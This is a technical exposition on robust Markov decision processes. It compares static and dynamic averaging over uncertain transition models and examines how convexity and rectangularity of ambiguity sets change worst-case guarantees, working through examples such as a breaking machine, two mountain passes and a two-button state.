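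In the example of Benyamine and colleagues, p is uniform between 0 and 1. The static average is the integral of 1/(1 − γp), which equals −log(1 − γ)/γ, and the dynamic average is the return of the mean model, which has p = 0.5. They evaluate the example at γ = 0.5, where the static average is 1.39 and the dynamic average is 1.33. At γ = 0.9, the averages are 2.56 and 1.82. As γ approaches 1, the dynamic average approaches 2, but the static average grows without limit. This is because the probability of surviving t periods is 1/(t + 1) when p is drawn once and kept fixed, and the sum of these probabilities over all t is infinite.

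They use the example to show that the static average does not satisfy the ordinary Bellman equation. At γ = 0.9, putting 2.56 into the right-hand side gives 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 2.56 ≈ 2.15, which is too low. The right-hand side multiplies the average survival probability by the average value of a running machine, but the two vary together: the machines most likely to survive are also the ones worth most if they do. Averaging both sides of v = 1 + γpv and keeping track of the covariance gives the exact gap:

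E[v] − 1/(1 − γE[p]) = γ Cov(p, v) / (1 − γE[p]).

If p is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, the covariance between p and the return is 0.344, and the gap is 0.9 × 0.344/0.37 ≈ 0.84. This matches the difference between the average of the returns, 3.54, and the return of the average model, 2.70.

### When staying longer is bad

Now change the reward and leave the probabilities alone. Suppose the system earns nothing while it stays in the state and earns 1 once, on the transition out of it. A robot trying to find its way out of a room has this kind of reward. The value satisfies v = (1 − p) + γpv, so

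v = (1 − p)/(1 − γp).

The return is 0.91 when p = 0.5 and 0.53 when p = 0.9, so the static average is 0.72. The mean model, with p = 0.7, has a return of 0.3/0.37 ≈ 0.81, so this time the dynamic average is higher.

The formula for v can be rewritten as

v = [1 − (1 − γ)/(1 − γp)]/γ,

which is a constant minus a positive multiple of the convex function from before. It is therefore concave, and Jensen's inequality runs the other way. The robot's chances of still being in the room are those in the table above. A fixed p makes very long stays more likely than a redrawn p does. Long stays are good for someone who earns 1 per period and bad for someone waiting for a single payment that loses value with time.

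The covariance formula also covers this case if the return of the mean model replaces 1/(1 − γE[p]). The covariance is now −0.038 and the gap is −0.09. Similar algebra works for any system that starts in the only state with uncertain transition probabilities, if p is the discounted probability of coming back to that state. The static average is higher than the return of the mean model when models with a higher p tend to have higher returns, and lower when they tend to have lower returns.

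Turning the reward into a cost is an even simpler way to reverse the sign. If the machine costs 1 per period while it runs, the static average is −3.54 and the dynamic average is −2.70.

Either the average of the returns or the return of the average model can be the lower of the two, so using the mean model is not always a cautious simplification. The mean model understates the value of a machine that earns reward until it breaks, but it also understates how long a robot may be stuck, and so overstates the robot's return. Lobo and colleagues write that the static model is less conservative than the dynamic one because it lets the decision-maker exploit information about the uncertain parameters. That is a good reason to expect a higher return from the static model when the decision-maker can learn something that affects its choice. The robot has only one action, so it cannot use the information,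 and its average return is lower under the static model.

### Different states that share an unknown number

The same unknown probability can also appear twice when no state is revisited. Suppose a component must pass two tests in sequence and earns a reward of 1 if it passes both. Each test is a separate state, and the component takes each test once. It passes each with probability p, which depends on the quality of the batch and is either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability.

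If both tests have the same p, the chance of passing both is

E[p²] = (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34.

The mean model gives each test a pass probability of 0.5, so under that model the chance of passing both is (E[p])² = 0.25. The average chance across the possible models is E[p²] = 0.34, and the difference of 0.09 is the variance of p. Discounting multiplies both figures by the same factor because the reward arrives at the same step in both cases.

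The sign of the difference can change here too. Suppose whatever helps a component pass the first test hurts it in the second, so its probability of passing the second is 1 − p. The chance of passing both is then 0.16 under either value of p, while the mean model still gives 0.25. The reward is the same as before, and only the dependence between the two states has changed.

Iyengar's urn has a dependence of this second kind, since a larger share of blue balls makes "not green" more likely and "red, given not green" less likely. Suppose the urn holds either 15 or 45 blue balls out of 90, with equal probability. Under the mean model, the probability of a red ball is 0.356, the product of the mean probabilities of "not green" (0.667) and "red, given not green" (0.533). The static average is 1/3, which is the true share of red balls.

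A single uncertain quantity often affects many transitions. A patient's sensitivity to a drug affects the transitions from every stage of the illness, and friction affects a robot's movements wherever the robot is. Averaging each transition probability separately ignores the resulting dependence between transitions, even in a problem with no loops.

A loop is also a case of sharing. If we label the machine's running state with the date, "running in period 1" and "running in period 2" become different states, and no dated state occurs twice. All of these states still have the same p, so the gap remains. It would close only if each date had its own independent p, as in the resampled model.

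### When the two averages agree

As noted earlier, two conditions together are enough to make the static and dynamic averages equal for a fixed policy:

- no trajectory leaves the same uncertain state more than once, and
- the transition probabilities at different states are independent of one another.

Neither condition is enough alone. The machine satisfies the second, because only one of its states is uncertain, but its averages still differ. The pair of tests satisfies only the first, and its averages differ too.

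The first condition is demanding. Lobo and colleagues note that Xu and Mannor assumed that the system visits each state only once in an episode, and call this assumption too strong because an infinite run through finitely many states must revisit some of them. Only the uncertain states matter, however, so it is sometimes realistic to assume that the system visits each of those at most once. For example, a system may pass through a few uncertain stages in order and then stay for ever in a final state whose behaviour the planner knows, such as "broken" in the machine example. A production line has this form if failed parts never go back for another attempt.

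The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If every state gives the same reward, the return is the same under every model. Opposite curvatures can also cancel. Suppose the system earns 1/9 in each period it spends in the state and another 1 on leaving. At γ = 0.9, the return is then 1.11 for every p, because the rewards for staying exactly offset the delay. The two averages coincide even though the system may revisit the state many times.

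### Estimating the gap

For larger systems, a second-order approximation shows roughly how big the gap is and where it comes from. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004) derive it in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* by expanding the matrix inverse. Here P̄ is the mean model, Δ = P − P̄ is a particular model's deviation from it, and X = (I − γP̄)^(-1). The entry X(k, i) is the expected discounted number of visits to state i, starting from state k and following the mean model. The values under the mean model are v̄ = Xr.

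Splitting P into P̄ + Δ in the Bellman equation v = r + γPv gives v = v̄ + γXΔv. Substituting this expression for v into its own right-hand side, over and over, produces the series

v = v̄ + γXΔv̄ + γ²XΔXΔv̄ + γ³XΔXΔXΔv̄ + …

Now average over the models. The term with a single Δ disappears, because deviations from the mean average to zero. Dropping every term after the one with two Δs leaves

E[v] − v̄ ≈ γ²XQv̄, where Q = E[ΔXΔ].

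If the transition probabilities at different states are independent, the entries of Q are

Q(i, j) = Σ_k Cov(P(k | i), P(j | i)) X(k, i).

Each covariance at state i is multiplied by X(k, i), the time the system spends in i after moving from i to k. If the system never returns to i, this factor is zero for every k, and the uncertainty at i contributes nothing. When different states share an unknown quantity, Q also contains covariances between the row at i and the row at another state l, weighted by X(k, l), the time the system later spends in l. These two kinds of term correspond to the two causes of the gap. The approximation is exact for the two tests because the return contains no power of p above the second.

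This form assumes that the expected one-step reward in each state does not depend on the model. If the reward depends on the next state, as it does for the robot, Mannor and colleagues add a term for the link between errors in the transitions and errors in the expected reward.

For the machine, the approximation reduces to

γ² Var(p)/(1 − γE[p])³ = 0.81 × 0.04/0.37³ ≈ 0.64,

compared with an exact gap of 0.84. For the robot it gives −0.07, compared with −0.09. It gets the sign right in both cases and about three quarters of the size. What is missing is the rest of the series. In the machine example the odd terms average to zero by symmetry, and each even term is 0.24 times the one before, so the terms add up as 0.64 + 0.15 + 0.04 + … and approach 0.84.

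The approximation is better when the models are close together. Mannor and colleagues justify it for deviations smaller than (1 − γ)/γ in some matrix norm, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9. The machine's deviation is 0.4, measured by the largest sum of absolute values in a row, so their justification does not cover it, although the series does converge in this case. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the approximate gap is 0.41 and the true gap is 0.74. An operator who starts from a uniform prior and sees the machine survive eight periods out of ten has a much narrower distribution for p. The approximate gap is then 0.34 and the true gap is 0.37, compared with a dynamic average of 3.08. With 800 survivals in 1,000 periods, the gap is about 0.006.

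Mannor and colleagues began with a slightly different problem, in which the true model is fixed and the estimate is random. The mathematics is nearly the same, since the estimated probabilities average to the true ones but the estimated returns do not average to the true return. Suppose p is really 0.7, and many analysts each observe the machine for five periods of operation and use the observed survival frequency in place of p. Their estimates of the return average 3.88, but the true return is 2.70. Much of the excess comes from the one in six analysts who see no failures and conclude that the machine will last forever. In the Bayesian version, the covariances come from the posterior instead of from repeated sampling, and with Dirichlet distributions they have almost the same form.

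Mannor and colleagues thought that correcting for this gap, which is a bias in the estimated value, was usually not worthwhile. They argued that the bias and variance of the estimate are of roughly the same order and typically much smaller than 1, so the standard deviation is much larger than the bias. In the records of a mail-order company with 1.72 million customers, they found that the standard deviation was still about 5% of the value when each estimate used about 1.5 million transitions.

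Comparing a variance with a bias depends on the unit of money, so the argument should use the standard deviation instead. As the number of observations n grows, the gap shrinks like 1/n and the standard deviation like 1/√n. After 1,000 observations of the machine, the gap is 0.006 and the standard deviation of the return is about 0.14. With p equal to 0.5 or 0.9, however, the gap is 0.84 and the standard deviation 1.72. The gap is easy to ignore when data are plentiful, but planners usually turn to robust methods because data are scarce, and the gap can then be about half the standard deviation. The gap may also differ between policies, so even a small one may affect which policy looks best.

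### A bound based on occupancy

An approximation gives no guarantee. Lobo and colleagues prove a bound that holds however far apart the models are. For a finite list of possible models, let h_ω be the vector of occupancies under model ω, and let ε₁ be the largest difference between any two of these vectors, measured by adding up the absolute differences over all states. Let r_max be the largest absolute reward. Their Theorem 5.1 states that

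|ρD − ρS| ≤ γ r_max ε₁/(1 − γ),

where ρS is the static return and ρD the dynamic one. In their paper these stand for a more general soft-robust objective, which can give extra weight to the bad models, and the plain averages are a special case.

The proof starts from the fact that a return is the sum over states of occupancy times reward. The static average uses the average of the occupancies under the different models, while the dynamic average uses the occupancies under the mean model. For the machine, the static and dynamic occupancies are 3.54 and 2.70 in the running state, and 6.46 and 7.30 in the broken state. The two returns can differ by at most r_max times the total difference between these occupancies, and a lemma bounds that difference by γε₁/(1 − γ). The proof assumes that the expected one-step reward in each state is the same under every model. The robot's reward does not meet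 this assumption directly, but one can move it to a separate state that the robot enters on leaving the room.

The idea behind the bound is sensible. If changing the model does not change where the system spends its time, then ε₁ is zero and the averages agree exactly. But the numbers can be very poor. The bad machine has occupancies of 1.82 running and 8.18 broken, and the good one 5.26 and 4.74. They differ by 3.44 in each state, so ε₁ is 6.89 and the bound is

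0.9 × 1 × 6.89/0.1 ≈ 62.

The actual gap is 0.84. The bound is vacuous in this example because every possible return lies between 0 and 10, so the gap is at most 10 even without the theorem.

Most of the slack comes from the step in the lemma that bounds each model's error separately and adds up the sizes, although errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Measuring how far each transition matrix is from the mean model keeps some of the cancellation. For the machine, this lowers the bound from 62 to about 12, which is still too high to be informative.

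Narrowing the uncertainty makes the bound looser relative to the gap, because the bound shrinks in proportion to the spread of the models while the gap shrinks with the square of the spread. If p is either 0.69 or 0.71, the bound falls to 2.4, which is at least below 10, but the gap falls to 0.0016. The bound is now about 1,500 times the true gap, up from 74 times.

The discount factor matters even more. With p equal to 0.5 or 0.9 as before:

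| γ | Static average | Dynamic average | Exact gap | Second-order approximation | Bound of Lobo and colleagues | Highest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.54 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 3.54 | 2.70 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 62 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 5.58 | 3.26 | 2.32 | 1.35 | 1,424 | 100 |

At γ = 0.5 the planner gives little weight to rewards beyond the next few periods, so the machine's type has little time to become apparent and the order of averaging barely matters. At γ = 0.99 the static average is 71% higher than the dynamic one, the second-order approximation misses two fifths of the gap, and the bound is more than fourteen times the highest return the machine could earn. For a policy simple enough to evaluate under each model, computing both averages directly takes less work than relying on either shortcut.

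## What convexity and rectangularity of the ambiguity set do

Worst-case planners rarely use an ambiguity set exactly as the evidence suggests it, because most such sets make the planning problem too hard to solve. They usually enlarge the set by adding mixtures of its models, by recombining parts of different models, or both. Either step can add a model under which a plan might fail, even if the plan was certain to succeed under every original model.

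### One road sign and two passes

A driver crosses a mountain range by pass A or pass B. Only one of them is open, and a road sign at the start sends every driver to it. The driver has no decisions to make. Two models are possible:

- In model 1, the start leads to A, A leads to success and B leads to failure.
- In model 2, the start leads to B, B leads to success and A leads to failure.

The driver gets through with probability 1 under both.

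Now mix the two tables entry by entry, with weight w on model 1. The start leads to A with probability w, A succeeds with probability w, and B succeeds with probability 1 − w. The driver gets through with probability

w² + (1 − w)²,

which is lowest at w = 1/2, where it equals 1/2.

Next, let each state have its own weight on model 1: x at the start, y at A and z at B. The driver gets through with probability

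xy + (1 − x)(1 − z).

With x = 1 and y = 0 this is zero. The sign points to A, as in model 1, but A is closed, as in model 2.

The three weights are the coordinates of a point in a cube, and each version of the ambiguity set is a different part of that cube:

| Models in the set | Part of the cube | Lowest chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|
| The two original models | two opposite corners | 1 |
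| Mixtures with one common weight | the diagonal between them | 1/2 |
| Each state's row from either model | all eight corners | 0 |
| Mixtures with a separate weight per state | the whole cube | 0 |

### Convexity

A set 𝒫 is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, meaning that wP + (1 − w)Q is in 𝒫 whenever P and Q are in 𝒫 and w is between 0 and 1. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set containing it. The convex hull of a finite list of models is the set of all their weighted averages.

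In the mixture with w = 1/2, the sign is right only half the time. Neither original model has a misleading sign, and a planner who is unsure which pass is open has no reason to expect one. The mixture is the mean model of a fair draw between the two models. By the earlier proof about resampling, it describes a mountain range where the open pass is redrawn at random after the driver has read the sign. If the model is drawn only once, the driver always gets through, whatever the probability of each model.

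The worst case falls because the return is nonlinear in the transition model. If it were linear, a mixture's return would be a weighted average of the original returns, so it could never be below the lowest of them.

Convexity is a mild assumption about a single probability. Someone who thinks a machine's survival probability could be 0.7 or 0.9 will usually accept 0.8 as well, and sets built from intervals are already convex. It is a much stronger assumption when the set is a list of rival hypotheses about, say, which pass is open.

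### Rectangularity

A set is s-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product over states:

𝒫 = ×_s 𝒫_s.

Each element of 𝒫_s gives the next-state probabilities for all actions at state s, and an adversary can combine any element of 𝒫_s with any element of 𝒫_s′ for another state s′. By Grand-Clément's equivalent test, the set is s-rectangular if, for any two models in it, every model that copies each state's rows from one or the other is also in the set.

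A set is sa-rectangular if it is a product over state-action pairs:

𝒫 = ×_(s,a) 𝒫_sa.

The adversary can now also choose separately for each action at the same state.

Under s-rectangularity, knowing the true transition probabilities at one state never rules out any of the possible probabilities at another. The example of the two passes violates this, because a sign pointing to A rules out A being closed. Under sa-rectangularity, knowing the true probabilities for one action also rules out none for the other actions at the same state.

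An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows how s-rectangularity differs from sa-rectangularity. A state has two buttons, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one. The planner does not know which is which, so the ambiguity set contains two models. Pressing a button at random reaches the good state with probability 1/2 under both. The set is s-rectangular because only one state has uncertain transitions. To be sa-rectangular, it would also have to include a model where both buttons lead to the bad state. No policy could then guarantee any chance of reaching the good state.

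### Rectangularisation

Planners often replace a set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, a step known as rectangularisation. For each state s, collect all the rows that appear there in some model:

𝒫(s) = { P(s) : P in 𝒫 }, and then Rec(𝒫) = ×_s 𝒫(s).

Any s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫 must include every combination of these rows across states, so it must contain Rec(𝒫). The sa-rectangular version applies the same construction to each state-action pair.

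Rectangularisation can only lower the worst-case return. Every model in 𝒫 is also in Rec(𝒫), so for any policy π,

min over P in Rec(𝒫) of ρ(π, P) ≤ min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

Since this holds for every policy, the best guarantee any policy can achieve cannot rise either. The same argument applies to the convex hull.

A guarantee computed for the larger set is therefore valid for the original one, but planning against the larger set may lead to a worse policy. Suppose the driver could also take a tunnel, which is open with probability 0.3. Following the sign always works under the two original models, but after rectangularisation its worst-case success probability is zero, so a robust planner chooses the tunnel.

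Dynamic programming can rectangularise a set without the planner intending it, because a robust Bellman update takes the worst row at each state separately. The update assigns the value 0 to pass A, because A is closed in model 2, and to pass B, because B is closed in model 1. It then assigns 0 to the start, even if the planner supplied only the two original models.

How much rectangularisation lowers the worst case depends on whether the same models are bad at every state. In the earlier example, a component must pass two tests, and p is unknown but is either 0.2 or 0.8. If p is the pass probability for both tests, the worst chance of passing both is 0.04. Rectangularisation doesn't change this, because 0.2 is the worse value for each test. If the second pass probability is instead 1 − p, rectangularisation lowers the worst case from 0.16 to 0.04, since it allows 0.2 at both tests. The worst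 case fell in the same way in Iyengar's urn example when the adversary could use a different urn at each stage.

Sets estimated from data can also link physically unrelated states. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives the example of a joint confidence region, which places a single limit on the total error across the transition table. A large error at one state then leaves less room for errors at others.

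A rectangular ambiguity set can have a substantially lower worst case than a joint confidence region with the same coverage. Suppose a part must pass 50 different tests, and in 1,100 independent trials of each test, 99% of parts passed. The estimated chance of passing all 50 is 0.61. Under the usual normal approximation, the worst case is about 0.51 for a joint 95% confidence region and about 0.37 for a rectangular set made of 50 separate intervals that together have 95% coverage. To reach 0.37, all 50 estimates must be too high by more than three standard errors at once.

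### Where convexity matters

It would often be convenient to exchange the max and the min in the robust planner's problem:

max over π of min over P of ρ(π, P) = min over P of max over π of ρ(π, P).

The right-hand side is never lower than the left because the planner sees the model before choosing the policy, whereas on the left the adversary sees the policy before choosing the model. When the two sides are equal, some robust optimal policy is also optimal for a single worst-case model.

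The button example shows how the equality can fail. Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the buttons. With γ = 0.9, a planner who knows the right button gets a discounted return of 0.9/0.19 ≈ 4.74, which is the right-hand side. The best stationary policy presses each button with probability 1/2 and guarantees 2.37.

The set becomes convex if the first button can be the right one with any probability p between 0 and 1. At p = 1/2 both buttons are equally good, so even a planner who knows the model earns only 2.37, and the two sides are equal. The best stationary policy still guarantees the same amount as before, but now no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. Under the two original models, a policy that remembers where the first press led could guarantee more.

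Grand-Clément proves that the exchange holds for every compact, convex, s-rectangular set. (A compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) The standard minimax theorems do not apply to ρ directly, because the return is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the model. His proof instead fixes a value function v and looks at one state at a time:

Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

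This expression is linear in the action probabilities when the rows are fixed, and linear in the rows when the action probabilities are fixed, so a minimax theorem applies at each state if 𝒫_s is convex. Rectangularity ensures that the worst rows from each state together form a model in the ambiguity set.

An sa-rectangular set does not need to be convex for the equation to hold. The adversary can pick the lowest-valued row for each action without knowing how often the policy will use that action, so it gains nothing by seeing the policy first. In the button example, the adversary makes both buttons lead to the bad state, so both sides of the equation are zero.

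Convexity also does not change the worst case of a fixed stationary policy under an s-rectangular set. The adversary minimises a linear function at each state, and a linear function reaches its minimum over a convex hull at one of the original points. This is why the eight corners and the whole cube gave the same answer for the two passes. The two-model set is not rectangular, and taking its convex hull lowered the worst case from 1 to 1/2.

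| Result, for a compact set | s-rectangular | sa-rectangular |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming gives the worst case of a stationary policy | holds without convexity | holds without convexity |
| Dynamic programming finds the best stationary policy | holds without convexity | holds without convexity |
| Max and min are exchangeable, and memory does not raise the guarantee | requires convexity | holds without convexity |
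| Some optimal policy is deterministic | can fail even with convexity | holds without convexity |

The last row describes a practical drawback of s-rectangular sets where randomising is awkward, as in medicine. But Grand-Clément shows that the planner needs to randomise over at most dim(𝒫_s) + 1 actions at each state s. If a single unknown number determines the transition probabilities at each state, as with the buttons, two actions are enough.

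### What a planner loses without rectangularity

Grand-Clément shows that no weaker condition can replace rectangularity if the condition has to work for every reward function. He proves that, for a compact set, robust dynamic programming gives the correct optimal value for the set's convex hull, for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors, only if that hull is s-rectangular.

He also shows that, with at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set must be s-rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some policy is optimal from every starting distribution. A simplified version of his example shows what goes wrong without s-rectangularity. The system starts in one of two states, each with probability 1/2, and only the first reward counts. The same unknown p, between 0 and 1, affects both states. In the first, the planner earns 1 − p on average.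 In the second, the planner can decline a bet and earn 0, or accept it and earn 2p − 1 on average.

The bet works as insurance because it pays well when p is high, which is when the first state pays badly. If the planner always declines, the worst-case average is 0, at p = 1. Accepting half the time gives an average of 1/4 for every p. But if the system is certain to start in the second state, there is nothing to insure against, and the planner should always decline. The best action in the second state therefore depends on how likely the system was to start in the first.

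Rectangularising the ambiguity set removes both this complication and the insurance. The adversary can then set p to 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, so the planner always declines, which guarantees a payoff of 0.

Rectangularity also makes it easier to improve a policy step by step. Under a compact, convex, s-rectangular set, if a stationary policy is not optimal from every state, changing it at a single state can raise its worst-case value in at least one state without lowering it in any other. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows how gradual improvement can fail with a non-rectangular set of only two models. In its example, every small change to a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 raises that cost, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Earlier papers had claimed that this could not happen for any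 compact set. Whether it can happen for s-rectangular sets is still an open problem.

### Sets that keep some of the coupling

Several researchers have looked for sets that link different states but still allow dynamic programming. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that a few underlying factors generate all the transitions:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i u_sa(i) w_i(s′).

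Each factor w_i is an unknown distribution over next states, and the planner knows the weights u_sa(i), which are non-negative and add up to 1. The system in effect draws a factor according to the weights and then draws the next state from that factor. Any ambiguity set fits this form if there are enough factors, so the restriction comes from a further assumption. The set is r-rectangular if the adversary can choose each factor independently of the others. (The r in the name is the number of factors, not the reward.)

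For example, if two states share a single factor w, their rows must be identical, so the possible models are the pairs (w, w). Rectangularisation would allow any pair (w, w′).

When rewards do not depend on the next state, planners can solve r-rectangular problems as easily as sa-rectangular ones, because adding an intermediate state for each factor makes the problem sa-rectangular. The system first moves with known probabilities to a factor, then with unknown probabilities from the factor to the next state. Since each original step now takes two, the enlarged problem uses a discount factor of √γ.

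But the coupling then has no effect on the worst case. Grand-Clément proves that every stationary policy has the same worst-case return under a compact r-rectangular set as under its sa-rectangularisation. For a given value function v, the worst choice of factor i is the one with the lowest average value Σ_s′ w_i(s′) v(s′). This choice is the same at every state and action that uses the factor, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing differently at different states. No r-rectangular set can therefore represent the link between the sign and the passes, because rectangularising the set with that link lowers the worst case from 1 to 0.

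This changes how to interpret the numerical results of Goyal and Grand-Clement. In two examples, their policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than a policy computed for an s-rectangular set, and they describe their sets as significantly less conservative. Since coupling does not raise the worst-case return, the advantage must come from differences in the size or shape of the sets. The advantage can still be real, since modelling shared quantities can tighten the estimates, as Schnitzer, Abate and Parker found.

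If rewards depend on the next state, the worst choice of a factor can differ between states, and the favourable results no longer hold. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and one factor in which the optimal policy needs memory. He also proves that even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard.

Another approach limits how many states can have transition rows that depart from their estimates at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed this in 2012 under the name "lightning does not strike twice". Suppose a part must pass five tests, each with an estimated pass probability of 0.9 and a worst possible value of 0.5. The estimated chance of passing all five is 0.59. The worst-case chance is 0.03 if every test can take its worst value, and 0.33 if only one can.

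An ambiguity set that limits how many states can depart from their estimated transition rows is not rectangular, because a departure at one state leaves fewer for the others. Dynamic programming works again once the state includes the number of departures remaining. At each step, the adversary either keeps the estimated row or uses a worse one and reduces that number by one. A policy that depends on the number remaining requires the planner to detect departures, which a single random transition may not reveal. The recursion also limits departures along each trajectory, so different trajectories can have departures at different states. The result may therefore be too pessimistic for a single fixed model with a limited number of bad states.

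The k-rectangular sets that the same three researchers introduced in 2016 generalise this idea. In an s-rectangular set, fixing the rows at some states never changes which combinations of rows are possible at the others. In a k-rectangular set, it can leave at most k different sets of possible combinations, so the planner can add a record of the current one to the state. A limit of one departure gives k = 2, because the allowance is either intact or used up. The example of the two passes also has k = 2. Once the row at the start is fixed, only one combination remains possible at A and B, and dynamic programming with this record gives the correct worst case of 1. The number of states to solve for grows with k, and the planner again has to know which rows have occurred.

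Many realistic sets fit none of these forms. Wang and Si point out that the factors behind a patient's transitions may act nonlinearly, and that uncertainty about one factor is usually related to uncertainty about another. They keep such sets but replace the discounted return with the long-run average reward per step. They also assume weak communication, which roughly means that any mistake can be undone. Max and min can then be exchanged without convexity or rectangularity, because a policy can learn which model holds and the reward lost while learning vanishes in the long-run average. With discounting, early mistakes still affect the return, so the result does not carry over to ρ.

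## The worst case against a fixed and against a changing adversary

An adversary who may change the model at every step can do at least as much harm to any policy as one who must keep it fixed, so the best guarantee a planner can secure is no higher against the changing adversary. In many problems the two adversaries are equally harmful, and a planner who expects a fixed model can prepare for a changing one without lowering the guarantee.

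### When the two worst cases are equal

The central result is Lemma 3.3 in the journal version of Iyengar's report. A stationary policy π has the same worst-case return against a fixed adversary as against a changing one if the return is discounted over an infinite horizon and the ambiguity set is rectangular.

The proof starts with the changing adversary. Let v(s) be the worst-case value of π when the system starts in state s. Then v satisfies

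v(s) = min over the rows at s of Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

At each state, some row attains the minimum. Because the set is rectangular, combining one such row from each state gives a single model P* in the set. Then v satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation for π under P*, whose only solution is the value of π under P*. An adversary who chooses P* at the start and never changes it therefore does as much harm as one who may change the model at every step.

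Iyengar allows for sets in which no row attains the minimum. He picks rows that come within ε of it, and the errors add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), which goes to zero with ε. He credits Bagnell, Ng and Schneider with a 2001 result that for convex sets the best stationary policy is the same against both adversaries. His lemma does not require convexity and covers every stationary policy, not only the best one.

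Grand-Clément reaches the same conclusion by treating the adversary as a planner. Once π is fixed, the adversary's action in each state is to choose a row, and its reward is the negative of the decision-maker's. This is an ordinary MDP, so the adversary has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic, which amounts to choosing one fixed model.

If the operator always pushes the machine, for example, and the survival probability lies between 0.7 and 0.9, a lower probability is worse in every period. The adversary therefore always chooses 0.7, and the worst-case return is 2.70 whether or not the adversary can change the probability between periods.

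The lemma matters in practice because planners often want protection against a model that stays fixed, while the standard algorithms assume one that can change. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) uses the equality in the other direction, looking for a robust policy by solving a series of ordinary MDPs.

Without rectangularity, the equality can fail, as it does for the driver and the two mountain passes. The driver always gets through if the model is fixed, but a changing adversary can close pass A after the sign has pointed to it. The equality can also fail when the policy is not stationary.

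### A planner who can learn

The two-button example from the previous section shows how much a non-stationary policy can gain. Let p be the probability that the first button leads to the good state, and 1 − p the probability that the second one does. The planner knows only that p is 0 or 1. With γ = 0.9, a planner who knew p would earn 4.74. The best stationary policy, which presses a random button every time, guarantees 2.37.

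Grand-Clément compares this with a policy that presses a random button once, sees where it leads, and presses the right button from then on. The first press succeeds half the time and all later presses succeed. Rewards arrive at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, so the expected return is

0.9 × (0.5 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.9 × (0.5 + 4.26) ≈ 4.29.

The return is the same for p = 0 and p = 1, so 4.29 is guaranteed. This is the best possible guarantee, because no policy can have a better than even chance of winning the first press under both models. Not knowing the model lowers the planner's return by only 0.45.

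The gain comes from remembering what happened on earlier presses, so a policy that depends only on the time cannot achieve it. If a policy fixes its action probabilities for every press in advance, its chance of succeeding on each press under p = 1 equals its chance of failing on that press under p = 0. Its returns under the two models therefore add up to 4.74, and the lower of them cannot exceed 2.37.

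The planner also does not need to keep learning forever. Grand-Clément shows that for any ε > 0, some policy comes within ε of the best guarantee and becomes stationary after finitely many steps, because discounting makes late rewards negligible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 44 steps total less than 0.1 after discounting.

But an adversary who can swap the buttons can exploit a planner who has learned which one is right. After the first press, the adversary knows which button the planner will press next and makes it the wrong one, so the learning policy earns only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A policy that alternates between the buttons does even worse, because the adversary can predict every press.

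| Policy | p fixed at 0 or 1 | p fixed anywhere from 0 to 1 | p is 0 or 1 and can change before each press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a random button every time | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Alternate between the buttons | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0 |
| Learn from the first press | 4.29 | 2.37 | 0.45 |

Only the first policy is stationary, and only its worst case is the same in all three columns.

The middle column shows what happens when the set becomes convex. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, the first press may mislead the planner. It points to the first button with probability p, and that button then succeeds with probability p. It points to the second with probability 1 − p, and that button succeeds with probability 1 − p. Each later press therefore succeeds with probability

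p² + (1 − p)²,

which is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. The guarantee falls from 4.29 to 2.37, which is the most that any policy can guarantee for the convex set.

### Why memory often cannot raise the guarantee

The adversary's choice of p = 1/2 defeats learning because even a planner who knew p would earn only 2.37. The same thing happens whenever the max and the min in the robust problem are exchangeable over stationary policies. As the previous section explained, they are exchangeable if the set is compact and sa-rectangular, or if it is compact, convex and s-rectangular. Grand-Clément derives the consequence for memory from a chain of comparisons, in which "any π" includes policies that depend on the whole history:

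max over any π of min over P of ρ(π, P)

≤ min over P of max over any π of ρ(π, P)

= min over P of max over stationary π of ρ(π, P)

= max over stationary π of min over P of ρ(π, P)

≤ max over any π of min over P of ρ(π, P).

The first step holds because a planner who sees the model before choosing a policy does at least as well as one who chooses first. The second holds because memory gives no advantage once the model is known. The third exchanges max and min, and the last holds because policies with memory include the stationary ones. The first and last terms of the chain are the same, so all its terms are equal, and some stationary policy achieves the best guarantee of any policy.

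By Iyengar's lemma, that stationary policy has the same guarantee against a changing adversary. No policy has a higher guarantee against the changing adversary than against the fixed one, so the best guarantee is also the same in both cases. A planner who has one of these sets and cares only about the worst case therefore doesn't need a policy with memory or need to know whether the model changes.

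This conflicts with a remark Iyengar makes just after his lemma. He observes that a changing adversary has no need to change when the planner's policy is stationary, but adds, without proof or example, that stationary policies are not the planner's best choice when the adversary is static. His paper assigns a separate set of distributions to each state-action pair, so the ambiguity set is sa-rectangular. If this set is also compact, the chain above proves that some stationary policy is optimal against a static adversary. The remark is therefore wrong for the sets his paper is mainly about, if it is read as a claim about worst-case returns.

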